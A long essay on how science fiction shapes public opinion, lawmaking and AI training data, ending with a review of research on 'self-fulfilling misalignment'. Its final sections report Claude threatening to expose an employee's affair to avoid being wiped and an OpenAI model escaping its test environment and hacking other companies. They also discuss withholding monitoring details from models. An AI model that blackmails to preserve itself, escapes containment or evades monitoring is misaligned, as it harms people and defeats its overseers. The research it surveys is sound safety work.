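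In the focus groups that Nader and colleagues ran before the survey, only one participant thought a disaster like the one in *The Terminator* was realistic, but expected it to happen very differently from the film. The participant imagined a system, brilliant in one way and stupid in another, that would burn the world by accident while optimising some product. This is much closer to Wiener's bottle factory than to Skynet, so at least one member of the public had separated the argument about misalignment from the best-known film about it.

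People who watch more science fiction are sometimes more enthusiastic about the technologies it depicts. In February 2024, researchers asked 1,015 American adults about copying a human mind into a computer and making other planets habitable, two technologies that don't exist yet. Films and television often show both going badly. In one episode of *Black Mirror*, visitors to a crime museum repeatedly electrocute an uploaded prisoner. Yet on a scale from 0 to 4, support for mind uploading was about 0.9 points higher among people who watched science fiction nearly every day than among people who rarely watched it, and support for making other planets habitable was about 0.5 points higher.

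For remaking planets, nearly all of that difference was associated with how absorbed people said they became in science fiction, as narrative transportation theory predicts. But the researchers scored anyone who rarely watched the genre as having no absorption, so watching and absorption were bound to be correlated. They also surveyed people only once, so the result could mean that people who already like the idea of living on Mars watch films about it.

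These surveys don't show that science fiction makes people oppose AI. Frequent viewers were more afraid of robots in one sample, more opposed to autonomous weapons in another, and keener on speculative technology in a third. Many fans of the genre hold all three attitudes at once.

### What people can imagine

A story might also change what people can imagine without changing what they expect. *Scary Robots* (Cave, Coughlan and Dihal, 2019) reported a nationally representative survey of the British public's reactions to eight common stories about AI, four hopeful (such as a life of ease) and four fearful (such as an uprising of machines). Most of the eight made people more worried than excited. Only 42% of respondents could give a plausible definition of AI, and 25% thought it meant robots. The survey was done more than three years before ChatGPT, when few people had knowingly used a system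 that could hold a conversation, so the answers are now mainly of historical interest.

Vicsek and Pinter (2026), in *Envisioning AI futures*, compared students' views before and after that change. They interviewed 60 students in Budapest, aged 19 to 23, none of them studying science or engineering. They interviewed half between October 2021 and April 2022 and the other half between October 2024 and February 2025. They asked the students to imagine a very bad future with AI and robots, then a very good one, and separately asked what they expected to happen.

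Fifty of the 60 students brought up science fiction without a prompt, though only 15 said they liked it. About a third used a title as shorthand for a whole future, and one answered, "Like the Matrix!" Eight said that science fiction had not influenced them, but seven of those eight mentioned it unprompted. Another student said, "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it." This supports the suspicion that few of Young and Carpenter's participants were unfamiliar with fictional killer robots before the study. It also means that counting the films someone has watched, as most of the surveys do, misses much of their exposure to science fiction.

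The students found good futures much harder to describe. They mentioned better healthcare, smart homes and robots that wash the dishes, which hardly differ from the present. Few could name a film with a future they would want. Vicsek and Pinter call this an imagination gap and attribute it to a shortage of "narrative templates" for good futures, whereas a student describing a catastrophe can take the plot, the turning point and the characters from a film. More than half of the students said the bad future was easier to talk about, and some said this was because a world in which everyone is content makes a dull story.

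They expected something milder. Only two thought science fiction highly realistic, six thought it entirely unrealistic, and nearly everyone else thought it exaggerated a real problem. They usually placed the worst scenarios one or two hundred years away. A few said relentlessly gloomy films had made them more favourable to AI.

In the later interviews the students relied less on science fiction, because they could talk about ChatGPT and similar tools instead. They worried more about misinformation, lost jobs and unfair decisions. Some thought the tools showed how exaggerated the films were, but others wondered what would come next if a machine could already talk so fluently.

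Vicsek and Pinter interviewed people carefully enough to notice things that a survey would miss, but a question about a terrible future with robots almost invites a reference to a film. The students' readiness to mention *The Matrix* shows that it is familiar and useful in conversation, not that they would have feared AI less without it. Thirty students in each period are also too few to measure how much opinion changed in Hungary, let alone elsewhere.

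### Arguments and real events

Brewer and colleagues describe a 2021 experiment that combined text with pictures. Some people read about AI as a source of social progress, and others read about it as a danger that might get out of control. Some also saw menacing AIs from films, such as Skynet, while others saw friendly helper robots. Support for AI was lowest among people given both the alarming text and the menacing images, and highest among those given both the hopeful text and the friendly robots. The films mattered as illustrations of the text's claims. However, another American experiment with similar texts found almost no effect on opinions, so the result may not be very robust.

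On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gave a talk at Harvard about the book's argument. He spoke for about thirteen minutes, then discussed objections with the physicist Greg Kestin and took questions. Before and after the event, the organisers asked the audience how likely AI was to cause human extinction or something similarly permanent, assuming that companies went ahead largely unhindered. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports that the average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9% among the 89 people whose answers were matched.

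In the audience, 61% gave the same answer both times, 33% raised their estimates and 7% lowered them. Answers shifted most among the fifteen people who had heard little about the subject, nine of whom raised their estimates while none lowered them. Of the ten who called themselves experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them. Kestin and Soares also report that the median answer rose from 50% to 70%, but this overstates the change. People chose from seven ranges, so the median could jump twenty points when only a few people moved up a range.

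An hour of argument therefore had a noticeable effect on newcomers, at least immediately after the talk. But the audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and it was already far more worried than AI researchers, whose median answer to a similar question in 2023 was 5%. There was no comparison group, and people who have just listened to a speaker may feel some pressure to agree with him, even anonymously. The speaker was also one of the two people who reported the results. Nobody has asked a similar audience the same question before and after an hour of *The Terminator*, so the talk's effect can't be compared with a film's.

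Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of tests that political consultants ran with groups of liberal and conservative men and women. Participants turned a dial while listening to a message to show how convincing they found each part. The July script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei as a reason to worry about catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

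For the August round, the consultants replaced the warnings with an account of a recent incident in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment, hacked other systems, including those of the AI company Hugging Face, and behaved deceptively. Most listeners had not heard of it, and many were horrified. According to Engagious, dangers that had seemed like conjecture in July now seemed real. Listeners also began to name films and programmes, including *2001*, *The Terminator*, *I, Robot* and *Star Trek*.

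The new script mentioned "science fiction" and "Hollywood", which gave listeners a strong hint, as the consultants acknowledge. It is therefore unclear whether the incident alone brought the films to mind, or whether the films made the incident more frightening. The script had also changed in other ways, for instance by replacing a claim that AI makes people stupid with one that it is dehumanising. The consultants don't report how many people took part or how far opinion moved.

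The consultants also don't name their client. The client's identity matters because a group that wants regulation would pay for this research hoping to find a message that works. The consultants' description suggests such a client. They call the tested message "a compelling narrative in support of safety guardrails" and dismiss the rival script, which promised great benefits from AI, as full of weak arguments. An organisation opposed to regulation might have written a stronger rival. Still, the July result is somewhat more believable because it is presumably not what the client hoped for. The consultants also found that people supported all six proposed regulations whether or not they worried about a catastrophe.

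This fits an argument in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) that direct talk of extinction does little to mobilise the public, and that campaigners should start from harms people can already see. The paper also cites *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war in Kansas, as fiction that made people pay more attention to an issue. After such a film, a person can think about nuclear war much more often without changing their mind about it. Most of the surveys on AI would not detect this because they measure opinion rather than attention.

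### Public concern in 2026

In September 2026 a Quinnipiac poll found that 73% of Americans were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival (Our World in Data, "No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI", November 2026). In July the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) found that 84% of Republicans, 85% of Democrats and 87% of independents thought AI posed at least some risk to society.

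In spring 2020, by contrast, 49% of the people whom Nader and colleagues surveyed were optimistic about AI's future and 20% were pessimistic. The surveys' questions differ too much to establish a trend, since someone can be optimistic about AI and still concerned about survival. But if opinion has become as negative as these figures suggest, fiction is unlikely to be the main reason. *The Terminator* was already 35 years old in 2020, and almost everyone knew it. Since then, people have used capable AI systems and read about real incidents involving them.

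Fiction could still affect how people interpret those incidents. Someone who hears that a program broke out of a test might think of a software fault or of Skynet, and might worry more if they think of Skynet. To test this, researchers would need to randomly assign people to two groups, describe the same incident to both, and mention films to only one. The August dial tests would have been more useful if they had included this comparison.

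### Testing Shelley's novels

None of these studies tests *Frankenstein* or *The Last Man*. Brewer and colleagues mention Frankenstein's monster only as the standard example of a technology that gets out of control, and did not ask participants about him. The films in these studies also fit the lost-control plot much better than the extinction plot, because they usually have a hero who survives and wins. No evidence shows whether reading about Verney alone in Rome makes people care more about human extinction.

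An experiment on *Frankenstein* would not be difficult to run. Researchers could give one group the creature's speech on the glacier, another a summary of the 1931 film, in which the creature has an abnormal brain, and a third something unrelated. They could then ask whether developers should stop building AI, look after it better, or engineer it more carefully. They would have to ask the same questions beforehand, because people who already hold one of these opinions tend to find it in the novel. A short extract would still be a poor substitute for reading the whole novel over a week, and the third group would already have some familiarity with the story, since almost every adult has heard of Frankenstein.

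## Frankenstein and other fiction in law and government

Politicians often mention novels and films, and these mentions are usually recorded. A mention shows that the politician knew the story and expected listeners to know it. To find out whether the story changed a decision, researchers also need to know what the government was already planning, and for a few cases the records are good enough to try.

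### Canning on emancipation

On 16 March 1824, six years after *Frankenstein* appeared, the British foreign secretary, George Canning, used it in the House of Commons to argue against freeing enslaved people quickly. Parliament had banned the slave trade in 1807 but not slavery. Canning was presenting a government order for Trinidad, which Hansard's *Consolidation Of The Criminal Law Of England* reproduces with his speech. Under the order, overseers could no longer whip women, or whip men to make them work, though they could still punish a man with up to 25 lashes in a day. Owners could no longer split up families by selling their members separately, and enslaved people could save money and buy their freedom.

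Thomas Fowell Buxton, a leading abolitionist, wanted to go further and free the children of people then enslaved. Canning replied that an enslaved African had a man's strength but "the intellect only of a child". He said that freeing such a man suddenly would produce a being like the one in "the splendid fiction of a recent romance". As Canning told the story, the hero builds a giant, cannot give it a sense of right and wrong, and recoils from it too late.

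Canning's version is a poor summary of the novel. Shelley's creature stops stealing the De Laceys' food when he notices that they are hungry, so he has a sense of right and wrong long before he kills anyone. Canning's description is closer to the creature in Peake's play, who cannot speak. The play had opened in London eight months earlier, but nothing in the speech shows whether Canning knew it.

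Canning was also attacking a plan that Buxton did not support. Buxton had just interrupted to say that he wanted to free only the children, and Canning said he was glad to hear it but made the comparison anyway. His arguments against Buxton's real plan did not depend on *Frankenstein*. He argued, for example, that adults would find their own slavery unbearable if they knew the next generation would be free.

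The novel almost certainly did not change the policy. The government had drafted the Trinidad order before Canning spoke, and he told the House that its own resolutions of the previous year had guided the government. In those resolutions, members had asked for freedom only as soon as it was compatible with the well-being of the enslaved, the safety of the colonies and the owners' property. The comparison may have reassured some of his listeners, but no one is known to have changed their mind because of it. Parliament passed an abolition act in 1833, but required most of the people it freed to keep working for their former owners, as "apprentices", until 1838.

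In the novel, the creature complains that his maker owes him care and has given him none. In his speech, Canning used the same story to justify keeping people enslaved who had every right to be free. His argument depended on the false claim that they had the minds of children. He even cited St Domingo, now Haiti, as a warning to the planters, although people who had freed themselves from slavery had been governing it for twenty years.

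Anyone who uses *Frankenstein* to argue for keeping an AI system under control also assumes that the system's mind lacks something. That assumption may be true this time. Enslaved people plainly had a right to freedom, whereas nobody knows whether any AI system has moral claims. But the novel's plot can't settle the question, and people who profit from control have a reason to answer it in their own favour.

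### Szilard's secret patent

H. G. Wells has a better claim than Shelley to have influenced a decision, because the man who made it gave him some of the credit. In *The World Set Free* (1914), Wells imagined that a scientist would learn to release the energy in atoms in 1933, and that countries would drop atomic bombs on one another in the 1950s. The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard read the novel in Berlin in 1932. In September 1933, by then a refugee in London, he read in a newspaper that Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist, had dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine". This annoyed him, and he soon thought of a way to do it. If one neutron could break up an atom and release two more neutrons, each of those could break up another atom, and so on. After eighty doublings there would be about a million billion billion neutrons. Szilard applied for a patent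 on the chain reaction in 1934.

Szilard did not remember getting the idea from Wells. In recollections published in 1978 as *Leo Szilard: His Version of the Facts*, he said that the novel had impressed him greatly but that he had taken it as fiction, and it had not made him wonder whether such things could happen. Wells's physics was also different. His bombs contain an invented element that keeps exploding for weeks, and he could not have used neutrons, which nobody discovered until 1932.

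Szilard credited Wells with showing him what a chain reaction would mean, and said this was why he did not want the patent to become public. He offered it to the War Office, which saw no need for secrecy, and then in 1936 to the Admiralty, which kept it secret.

People can misremember why they did something decades ago, but a letter from the time supports Szilard's account. In March 1934 he sent pages of the novel to Hugo Hirst, the founder of Britain's General Electric Company, and suggested that the writers' forecast might prove more accurate than the scientists'. So he did have Wells in mind when he was applying for patents. He might have wanted secrecy anyway, since he had just fled the Nazis and had good reason to keep a possible weapon from them. Wells probably strengthened that wish and may have given Szilard a clearer idea of what he was hiding.

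The idea had also begun with a scientist, the chemist Frederick Soddy. Wells took it from Soddy's popular book on radium and dedicated the novel to the book.

### Reagan and *WarGames*

In the film *WarGames* (1983), a teenager looking for computer games breaks into a military computer and nearly starts a nuclear war. President Ronald Reagan saw it at Camp David on 4 June 1983, according to The War Zone's *The Movie War Games Inspired President Reagan To Take Cybersecurity Seriously*. MEL Magazine's *Could something like this really happen?* recounts that four days later he described the plot to a room of cabinet members and congressmen, none of whom had seen it.

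Reagan then asked General John Vessey, the country's top military officer, whether someone could break into the government's most sensitive computers. According to Fred Kaplan's book *Dark Territory*, Vessey came back a week later and told him "the problem is much worse than you think". Fifteen months of memos, studies and meetings followed. On 17 September 1984 Reagan signed NSDD-145, a directive that called for a coordinated effort to protect the government's telecommunications and computer systems.

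Vessey had passed Reagan's question to Donald Latham, a former National Security Agency (NSA) analyst who dealt with the agency for the Pentagon. Kaplan (2016) reports that Latham supplied the answer and later became the directive's main author. This is unusually good evidence that the film mattered, but it also suggests that Latham already knew about the problem and used the president's interest to address it. The directive put the NSA in charge of securing the nation's computers, including private ones, a lesson few viewers would draw from *WarGames*. Jack Brooks, a Texas congressman who did not want a spy agency in that role, got a law passed to override the directive.

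There were reasons to act besides the film. In November 1983 Reagan signed a separate directive on officials' telephones and radios, because foreign intelligence services could intercept them. *NSDD-113 on Security of Government Communications*, from the Federation of American Scientists, quotes this reasoning. That year the FBI identified a group of young hackers from Milwaukee who had broken into computers at the Los Alamos nuclear laboratory and elsewhere. Some directive on computer security would probably have come eventually. The film most likely led the president to ask about the problem in 1983 instead of later. Most retellings depend on Kaplan, so their agreement adds little to his evidence.

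*WarGames* is also about losing control of a machine. The military has put the computer in charge of launching its missiles, and the computer can't tell a simulated war from a real one, much as Norbert Wiener had feared. But Reagan's question was about the intruder, and the directive it led to addressed break-ins rather than the danger of giving a machine control of weapons.

### The European Parliament's electronic persons

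On 16 February 2017 the European Parliament adopted *Civil Law Rules on Robotics*, a resolution asking the European Commission to propose EU rules on robots. Its first recital, a background statement before the requests, cites Frankenstein's monster, Pygmalion, the golem and Čapek's robots as evidence that people have long fantasised about building intelligent machines. Mady Delvaux of Luxembourg, the member in charge of the text, told Robohub that she had studied classical literature, which may explain why the recital mentions Pygmalion.

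The same sentence is in the European Parliament's *Draft Report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules* (2016), but the draft also contained a much more alarming recital, its closest passage to an AI apocalypse story. The recital warned that AI might surpass human intelligence within a few decades and that, if people were unprepared, this could threaten their ability to control their "own creation" and "to ensure the survival of the species". In the European Parliament's *Report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), from January of that year, the committee reduced the recital to a remark that AI could surpass human intelligence in the long term, but kept the sentence about Frankenstein.

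The resolution is best known for suggesting that the most sophisticated robots might one day become "electronic persons", responsible for paying for damage they cause. This was one of several options that Parliament asked the Commission to examine. If a delivery robot that has learned its own routes knocks someone down, the victim may be unable to show that the manufacturer, the owner or anyone else was at fault. If the robot were a legal person, as a company is, the victim could claim against it and be paid from a fund attached to it. Elsewhere in the resolution, Parliament wrote that for the present a human, not a robot, must be responsible.

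The proposal came from this liability problem, which can be understood without *Frankenstein*. Critics worried that manufacturers would use electronic persons to escape responsibility. Victor could have benefited in the same way, since he might have owed William's family nothing if the creature had been a separate legal person.

One of the critics, the French law lecturer Nathalie Nevejans, had already written a study for Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee. The University of Oxford (2017) quotes from its section on the "Western fear of the robot", where she warned that people's cultural heritage might make them react badly to the term "smart robot". In March 2018 she wrote an open letter urging the Commission not to create electronic persons. According to RENFORCE Blog (2018), she objected that the idea relied on a science-fiction assumption that no human could be held liable for what an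 autonomous robot did. Nevejans thus thought fiction led people to fear robots too much and to overestimate their independence.

The Commission never proposed electronic persons. In October 2020 Parliament itself said that AI systems did not need legal personality, and the EU's AI Act of 2024 places its duties on the companies and people who supply and use AI. SCL's *A Call to Regulate Frankenstein* (2017) joked that one could not tell which century had inspired the legislator. The recital seems to have been decorative, since none of the requests that follow depend on it.

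Asimov has a slightly stronger claim to influence, because Parliament wrote that his Three Laws must be regarded as directed at robots' designers and users, since the Laws can't be turned into computer code. But *Asimov for Lawmakers* (De Cooman and Petit, 2023) points out that his stories describe the Laws failing. Lawmakers might therefore have cited the stories as a warning about drafting.

### Whether fiction distorts AI policy

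Opponents of strict AI regulation often say that its supporters have watched too many films. In 2016 a Washington think tank complained, in ITIF's *Policymakers, Don’t Take Your Clues from “Techno-pocalypse” Movies* (2016), that warnings about losing control of AI were a form of paranoia with a long history in popular culture. Technology Liberation Front's *Why the Endless Techno-Apocalyptica in Modern Sci-Fi?* (2022) added that policy based on such fears could slow or even halt progress in medicine, transport and much else. A more careful legal version of the argument appeared after calls for a pause in 2023. It runs roughly as follows:

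1. For decades, films and television have shown computers and robots that rebel and kill people.
2. Research in social science suggests that such stories make audiences see AI more negatively.
3. This negative view lies behind proposals to pause AI development, ban it for a time, or license it.
4. These policies have serious costs. People tend to stick with whatever arrangement they have, so a pause could be hard to end, and licensing could hold back innovation and make a country less competitive.
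5. Lawmakers should therefore allow for the influence of science fiction before they decide.

The first step is true, but the second has weaker support, because surveys and experiments have found small and inconsistent effects on public opinion.

The third step has the least evidence, although it needs the most, and its supporters tend to leave it unstated. Even if films frighten the public, the people who propose a policy may have other reasons for it. Fortune (2023) reported that the 29 March 2023 call for a pause came from AI researchers and industry figures. They asked companies to stop training the latest systems temporarily or, failing that, governments to impose a moratorium. In their open letter, they asked whether people should develop nonhuman minds that might replace them, which is close to what Victor feared in Orkney. But they also mentioned propaganda, lost jobs, and developers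 who could not understand or predict their own systems. Supporters of regulation can now also cite real incidents, such as the OpenAI model that escaped its test environment and hacked other companies. Governments also license medicines, aircraft and nuclear power stations, and few people attribute those rules to films.

The costs in the fourth step are real, regardless of any films about robots. But a preference for existing arrangements also protects the absence of regulation, which can be just as hard to change once companies have built their businesses on it. A legislature worried that a pause would be hard to lift could give it an end date.

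The conclusion is modest and partly right. A lawmaker who pictures the Terminator may put too much effort into stopping armed robots and too little into checking software. But "allowing for" fiction is difficult without knowing how much of someone's opinion came from it, and the correction would also have to cover cheerful stories and company advertising.

California's bill SB 1047 shows that this dispute may have little effect on a government's decision. The bill would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to take precautions against catastrophes. Creative Collaboration's *From sci-fi to state law* (2024) reports that critics called the bill's focus on future threats to humanity overblown and likened the fears behind it to science fiction, while the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio defended it on other grounds. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed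 it in September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might turn out to be just as dangerous.

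## Stories about AI as training data for AI systems

Language models learn from text that includes a great deal of writing about AI. Some researchers therefore worry that training on stories about rebellious machines could make a model more likely to rebel. Unlike voters and legislators, who usually have some opinion about machines before they see a film about AI, a model has no opinions before training.

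### From predicting text to playing an assistant

Developers train a language model in two main stages. In the first, pretraining, they feed a neural network hundreds of billions of words or more from websites, books and other sources, and adjust it until it is good at predicting what comes next. To predict well, the network has to learn facts, styles and how different kinds of character behave. If a computer in a story learns that the crew plans to disconnect it, a good model will predict that the computer fights back, because fictional computers usually do.

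After pretraining, the model can continue almost any text in almost any voice, but it isn't yet a useful assistant. In the second stage, post-training, developers train it on examples of good conversations and then reinforce the kinds of answers that people or other AI systems rate highly. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes pretraining as learning to simulate many characters and post-training as selecting and refining one of them, the Assistant.

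Post-training can't cover every situation, so in an unfamiliar one a model may fall back on what it learned in pretraining about how an AI behaves. If most of the AIs in its training data lied and schemed, it may do the same. Researchers use the term "self-fulfilling misalignment" for misaligned behaviour that an AI system learns from text describing AI as misaligned.

### The creature's reading

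Shelley's creature also learns what he is from whatever text he comes across. In the forest he finds a bag containing Milton's *Paradise Lost*, a volume of Plutarch's *Lives* and Goethe's *The Sorrows of Young Werther*. He learns despondency from Goethe's hero, who kills himself over a hopeless love, and admiration for peaceful lawgivers from Plutarch. He takes *Paradise Lost* for a true history and compares himself first with Adam and then with Satan, because he envies the family in the cottage. He realises that he would have had different feelings if a young soldier eager for slaughter had introduced him to humanity.

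The creature then reads Victor's journal, the only text he has about himself. Victor wrote it in disgust, and the creature sickens as he reads. Michael Falk's article "Artificial Stupidity" also compares the creature's education with how AI systems learn.

The creature differs from a language model in several ways. He has feelings before he can read, and he can check his books against the family he watches. He finds a role to compare himself with in Milton, but he declares war on humanity only after Felix beats him. A language model has no experience before it is trained on text, so its character has to come from that text and from later training. It also learns from millions of documents instead of four, which makes any single novel much less important. Its developers continue to correct it after pretraining, whereas Victor abandoned the creature.

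### Where the hypothesis came from

Alexander Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, named self-fulfilling misalignment in a March 2025 post, "Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models". Others had written about related ideas since at least 2022. In Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*, Turner called the problem "pretty hypothetical" but thought the mechanism was probably real. He had noticed that AI systems now misbehave in ways that closely match what bloggers and researchers had predicted. The predictions may have been right, researchers may look only for what they expect, or the predictions may have helped cause the behaviour.

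Transformer describes a small experiment that shows how a description of an AI in training data could shape a model's behaviour. Researchers trained a model on sentences stating that a chatbot called Pangolin answers in German and that a company called Latent makes Pangolin. When they told the model it was Latent's AI, it answered in German.

During training, Anthropic's Claude 4 sometimes acted like the deceptive AI in one of the company's own research projects, probably because public transcripts from the project had ended up in the training data. This resembles the creature reading Victor's journal more than someone reading a novel, because the transcripts were a developer's record of its own work.

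### Adding and removing text about AI

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) reports the first controlled test, which compared models that differed mainly in the amount and kind of text about AI in their training data. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network), which is small by current standards, and was trained on about 550 billion tokens (pieces of words).

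The researchers trained one model on ordinary web text. For a second model, they used a filter to remove most text about AI, including anything that mentioned villains such as HAL 9000, and replaced it with other web text. The filter flagged about 9% of the documents. They trained the others on ordinary text plus either documents about AI systems behaving badly or documents about AI systems behaving well. When the researchers spread these added documents throughout pretraining, the documents made up about 1% of the pretraining data.

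Other language models wrote nearly 15 million of the added documents for the experiment, as research papers, news articles, textbook chapters, science fiction passages and film summaries. None of the added documents was a published novel. Each document described an AI facing a particular dilemma and explained its choice.

Tice and colleagues measured misalignment by giving the models 4,174 dilemmas, each with two possible actions. In one, the model must design its successor and can either make it follow the developers' goals or secretly make it follow the model's own. Claude wrote this question from a passage in *AI 2027*, a scenario that critics had dismissed as fiction. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action on the questions that matched the added documents.

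| Text about AI in pretraining | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 35% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 31% |
| Misaligned AI added throughout | 51% | 27% |
| Misaligned AI added only at the end | 74% | 46% |
| Aligned AI added throughout | 9% | 13% |
| Aligned AI added only at the end | 1% | 15% |

Memorisation alone doesn't explain the fall from 45% to 9%, because misaligned choices also fell from 40% to 6% on 1,503 textbook questions for which nobody had generated documents. Most of the benefit remained after post-training, which was identical for every model.

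The evidence that bad examples do harm is weaker. Random guessing would give 50%, so a rise from 45% to 51% takes the model from slightly better than chance to about chance. On the textbook questions, the documents about misaligned AI made no difference when the researchers spread them throughout pretraining. After post-training, that model chose the misaligned action less often than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that training on examples of bad behaviour may make it easier to train a model out of that behaviour later. The documents did lasting harm only when the model was trained on them last, whereas real science fiction is scattered through the training data.

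Removing text about AI helped, though the benefit was smaller after post-training. But the filter removed news and research as well as fiction, so the experiment can't show which of them caused the harm.

In a side experiment, the closest they came to testing novels, the researchers rewrote out-of-copyright fiction to include admirable AIs, such as a *Huckleberry Finn* with a cheerful and steadfast AI companion. They also generated nearly 29,000 stories about a virtuous being with an unfamiliar name. Both sets worked much less well than the documents in the main experiment. Much of a story is scenery, plot and other characters, and the main documents also resembled the test questions far more closely. If fiction about good AIs had so little effect on these models, fiction about bad ones might also have little effect, although larger models may learn more from a story.

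The researchers could afford only one training run for each mixture, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. In the test, the models also only had to choose between two sentences, which is easier than behaving well through a long task.

### What Anthropic has said about science fiction

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* that AI models learn from many stories in which AIs rebel, and that this might shape their expectations of themselves and lead them to rebel too. He listed this among other strange possibilities, such as a model deciding that humanity deserves to die for eating animals, or that it is playing a video game and has to defeat every other player. He doubted that training inevitably makes an AI seek power, and suggested that some AIs might instead pick up a power-hungry personality from fiction.

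The next month, Anthropic wrote that being an AI "comes with some concerning baggage", citing HAL 9000 and the Terminator, and proposed adding better role models to the training data.

Anthropic's most detailed evidence came in May. In an earlier test, Claude had read a fictional company's emails and learned that an employee called Kyle, who was having an affair, was about to wipe it. It often threatened to expose the affair. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) asked whether post-training had accidentally rewarded this kind of behaviour or merely failed to prevent it, and concluded that it was mostly the latter. Nearly all of Claude's safety training had consisted of ordinary chats, so when Claude had to act on its own with access to a company's email, it treated the situation as the start of a dramatic story and did what an AI in such a story would do.

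Part of their evidence was that Claude misbehaved more in a similar test when the AI had a different name, as if the safety training had attached to the character called Claude. They also trained models on new stories about AIs that behave well, none of them specifically about blackmail, and the models then misbehaved less. A larger set of such stories, mixed with documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's description of the character it wants Claude to have), reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Because the two were mixed, this result doesn't show the effect of the stories alone.

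Kutasov and colleagues thought Claude had most likely learned its expectations about AI from science fiction. Anthropic publicly blamed "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation", according to *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act "evil"*.

*Anthropic’s focus on hyperstition*, a critic's reply, offers two other explanations that fit the same data. Hyperstitions are ideas that make themselves come true. Claude may have drawn on stories about human blackmailers and taken the role of the disgruntled employee, or post-training may have given it a mild tendency to seek power. In either case, many new stories about kind AIs could have suppressed the behavior without revealing its cause. A commenter answered that the effect of the stories at least showed that pretraining still matters after post-training, which is right but doesn't show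 that science fiction in particular was the cause.

The test itself makes the critic's first explanation more plausible. An Anthropic researcher quoted by Willison (2026) said the exercise was meant to produce results "visceral enough to land with people". The scenario combined an affair, a threat and a deadline, as a thriller would, and a model never trained on text about robots could still predict how the scene was supposed to continue. The news site Silicon Canals also pointed out that Anthropic had not proved that science fiction novels in particular caused the blackmail.

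Anthropic also has an interest in the answer, because the company looks better if its product learned to misbehave from novels than from its own training methods. However, Kutasov and colleagues mainly attribute the misbehaviour to gaps in Anthropic's safety training, although the public statement left a different impression.

### Attempts to repeat the result

OpenAI tried part of Tice and colleagues' experiment on a larger model and published the results in March 2026 as *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* Researchers gave one copy of the model 230,000 of the documents about aligned AI, gave another the same number about misaligned AI, and gave a third neither. They then trained all three to reason about mathematics, code and other problems, without any safety training that might have hidden the documents' effect.

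On the original two-choice questions, the models still ranked in the expected order, though the gaps were smaller. On more realistic conversations, the documents about misaligned AI mostly helped as much as the documents about aligned AI, and in one test they helped more. When the models had to carry out tasks, there was no significant difference on average. If the models simply imitated the AIs in their training documents, the documents about misaligned AI should have made them behave worse. OpenAI suggests that both sets may have helped by making the subject of alignment more prominent.

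Later training can also override what a model learned from a large amount of text. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) invented a game in which a model chooses which of five ships to send on a trading run. They first trained the model on 190 million tokens about dispatchers who follow a charter of fair rules, even when another ship is cheaper. They then trained it on 8,192 examples in which the charter and the cheapest price gave the same answer. When the researchers later made the two conflict, the model followed the charter 90% of the time.

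A second version of the experiment changed 164 of the practice examples, or 2%, so that the cheapest ship won in violation of the charter. The model then followed the charter only 13% of the time, although it could still reproduce the rules and its answers expressed a preference for them. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes to make AI safe by training it on good stories. But a model trained on text about profit-seeking dispatchers was also easy to shift, which suggests that a little contrary training might counteract a large amount of training text about Skynet.

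Other work in 2026 suggests that what a model reads has more influence on its behaviour. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, gave two models the same alignment training but different documents about how they should behave, and the models adopted different values. In *Story Imprinting* (2026), researchers found that a model can pick up bad behaviour from stories with no AI in them. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 6,000 very short stories about people giving and receiving advice. In 100 of the stories, the adviser is helpful until someone insults him, and then gives subtly harmful advice. After training, the model gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations where the user insulted it and in none where the user stayed polite.

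This is roughly what happens to Shelley's creature. *Story Imprinting* also found that the model learned most from characters who resembled it. When helpful characters habitually talked about bees and dismissive ones about crows, the model talked about bees. Shelley's creature, who is articulate and gathers firewood for strangers, resembles an AI assistant more than the Terminator does, so he might be a worse influence on one if the same holds for ordinary training data. Nobody has tested this, and the paper's stories made up all of the model's extra training, whereas a novel is a tiny part of ordinary training data.

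### Filtering, better stories and later training

Developers could filter out frightening text about AI before pretraining. Tice and colleagues found that this was less effective than adding examples of AI behaving well, perhaps because their filtered training data contained almost no text about an AI in a difficult situation. Many of the added examples describe an AI that considers deceiving people and decides against it, so training on them requires including text about deception.

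A filter would also be hard to design. The critic of Anthropic would remove stories about psychotic machines such as Skynet but keep essays on instrumental convergence, the principle that most goals give an AI reasons to seek power. Removing every trace of the principle would mean removing much of history, including the Spanish conquest of the Americas. A capable AI system could probably work out the principle anyway, and with internet access it could find what its developers had hidden.

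The case for filtering out security details is stronger. Alek Westover of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, argues that a model that has never read how developers monitor it would have to work out how to escape detection, and would be more likely to make a mistake that people notice. Developers could also keep the stories and label them as good or bad during pretraining, so that a model learns what a bad AI is without learning to be one.

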